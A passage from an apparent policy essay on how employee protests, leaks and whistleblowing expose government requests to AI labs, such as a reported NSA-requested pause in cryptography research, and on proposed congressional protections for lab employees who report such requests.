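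Google's employees may have less influence than they once did. In 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel. Several labs now compete for defence work, so employees at one lab can make a deal embarrassing but would probably need employees at other labs to join them to prevent it.

### How long a secret lasts

Leaks, whistleblowers, records requests and staff protests have uncovered things that formal overseers missed or knew about but could not discuss. How quickly they work depends on how many people know. Thousands of Google employees could read internal messages about Maven, and their protest began within months of the contract. Bulk collection of telephone records went on for about 12 years before Snowden exposed it, because the people who knew faced prison if they talked.

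The pause in cryptography research became public faster, within about two months of Anthropic reportedly stopping work. Most people at a lab have no clearance, and many have friends at rival companies. If the NSA gets the rules that Reuters described, and researchers need clearances to work on sensitive cryptography, an employee who revealed a similar pause could be prosecuted as well as fired.

A careful leaker could disclose that the NSA had asked three labs to stop, but leave out the mathematics and any details of how to break anything. But leakers may misjudge what is dangerous, and journalists who receive thousands of files can make mistakes even when they try to protect secrets.

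Congress could reduce the need for leaks by protecting any lab employee who tells an intelligence committee about a government request, whether or not the lab has a contract. It could also let the employee sue if the company retaliates. The committee would still have to act on the information. If its members stayed silent, as they had to about the telephone records, the employee would have to choose between leaking and staying silent, as Snowden did.
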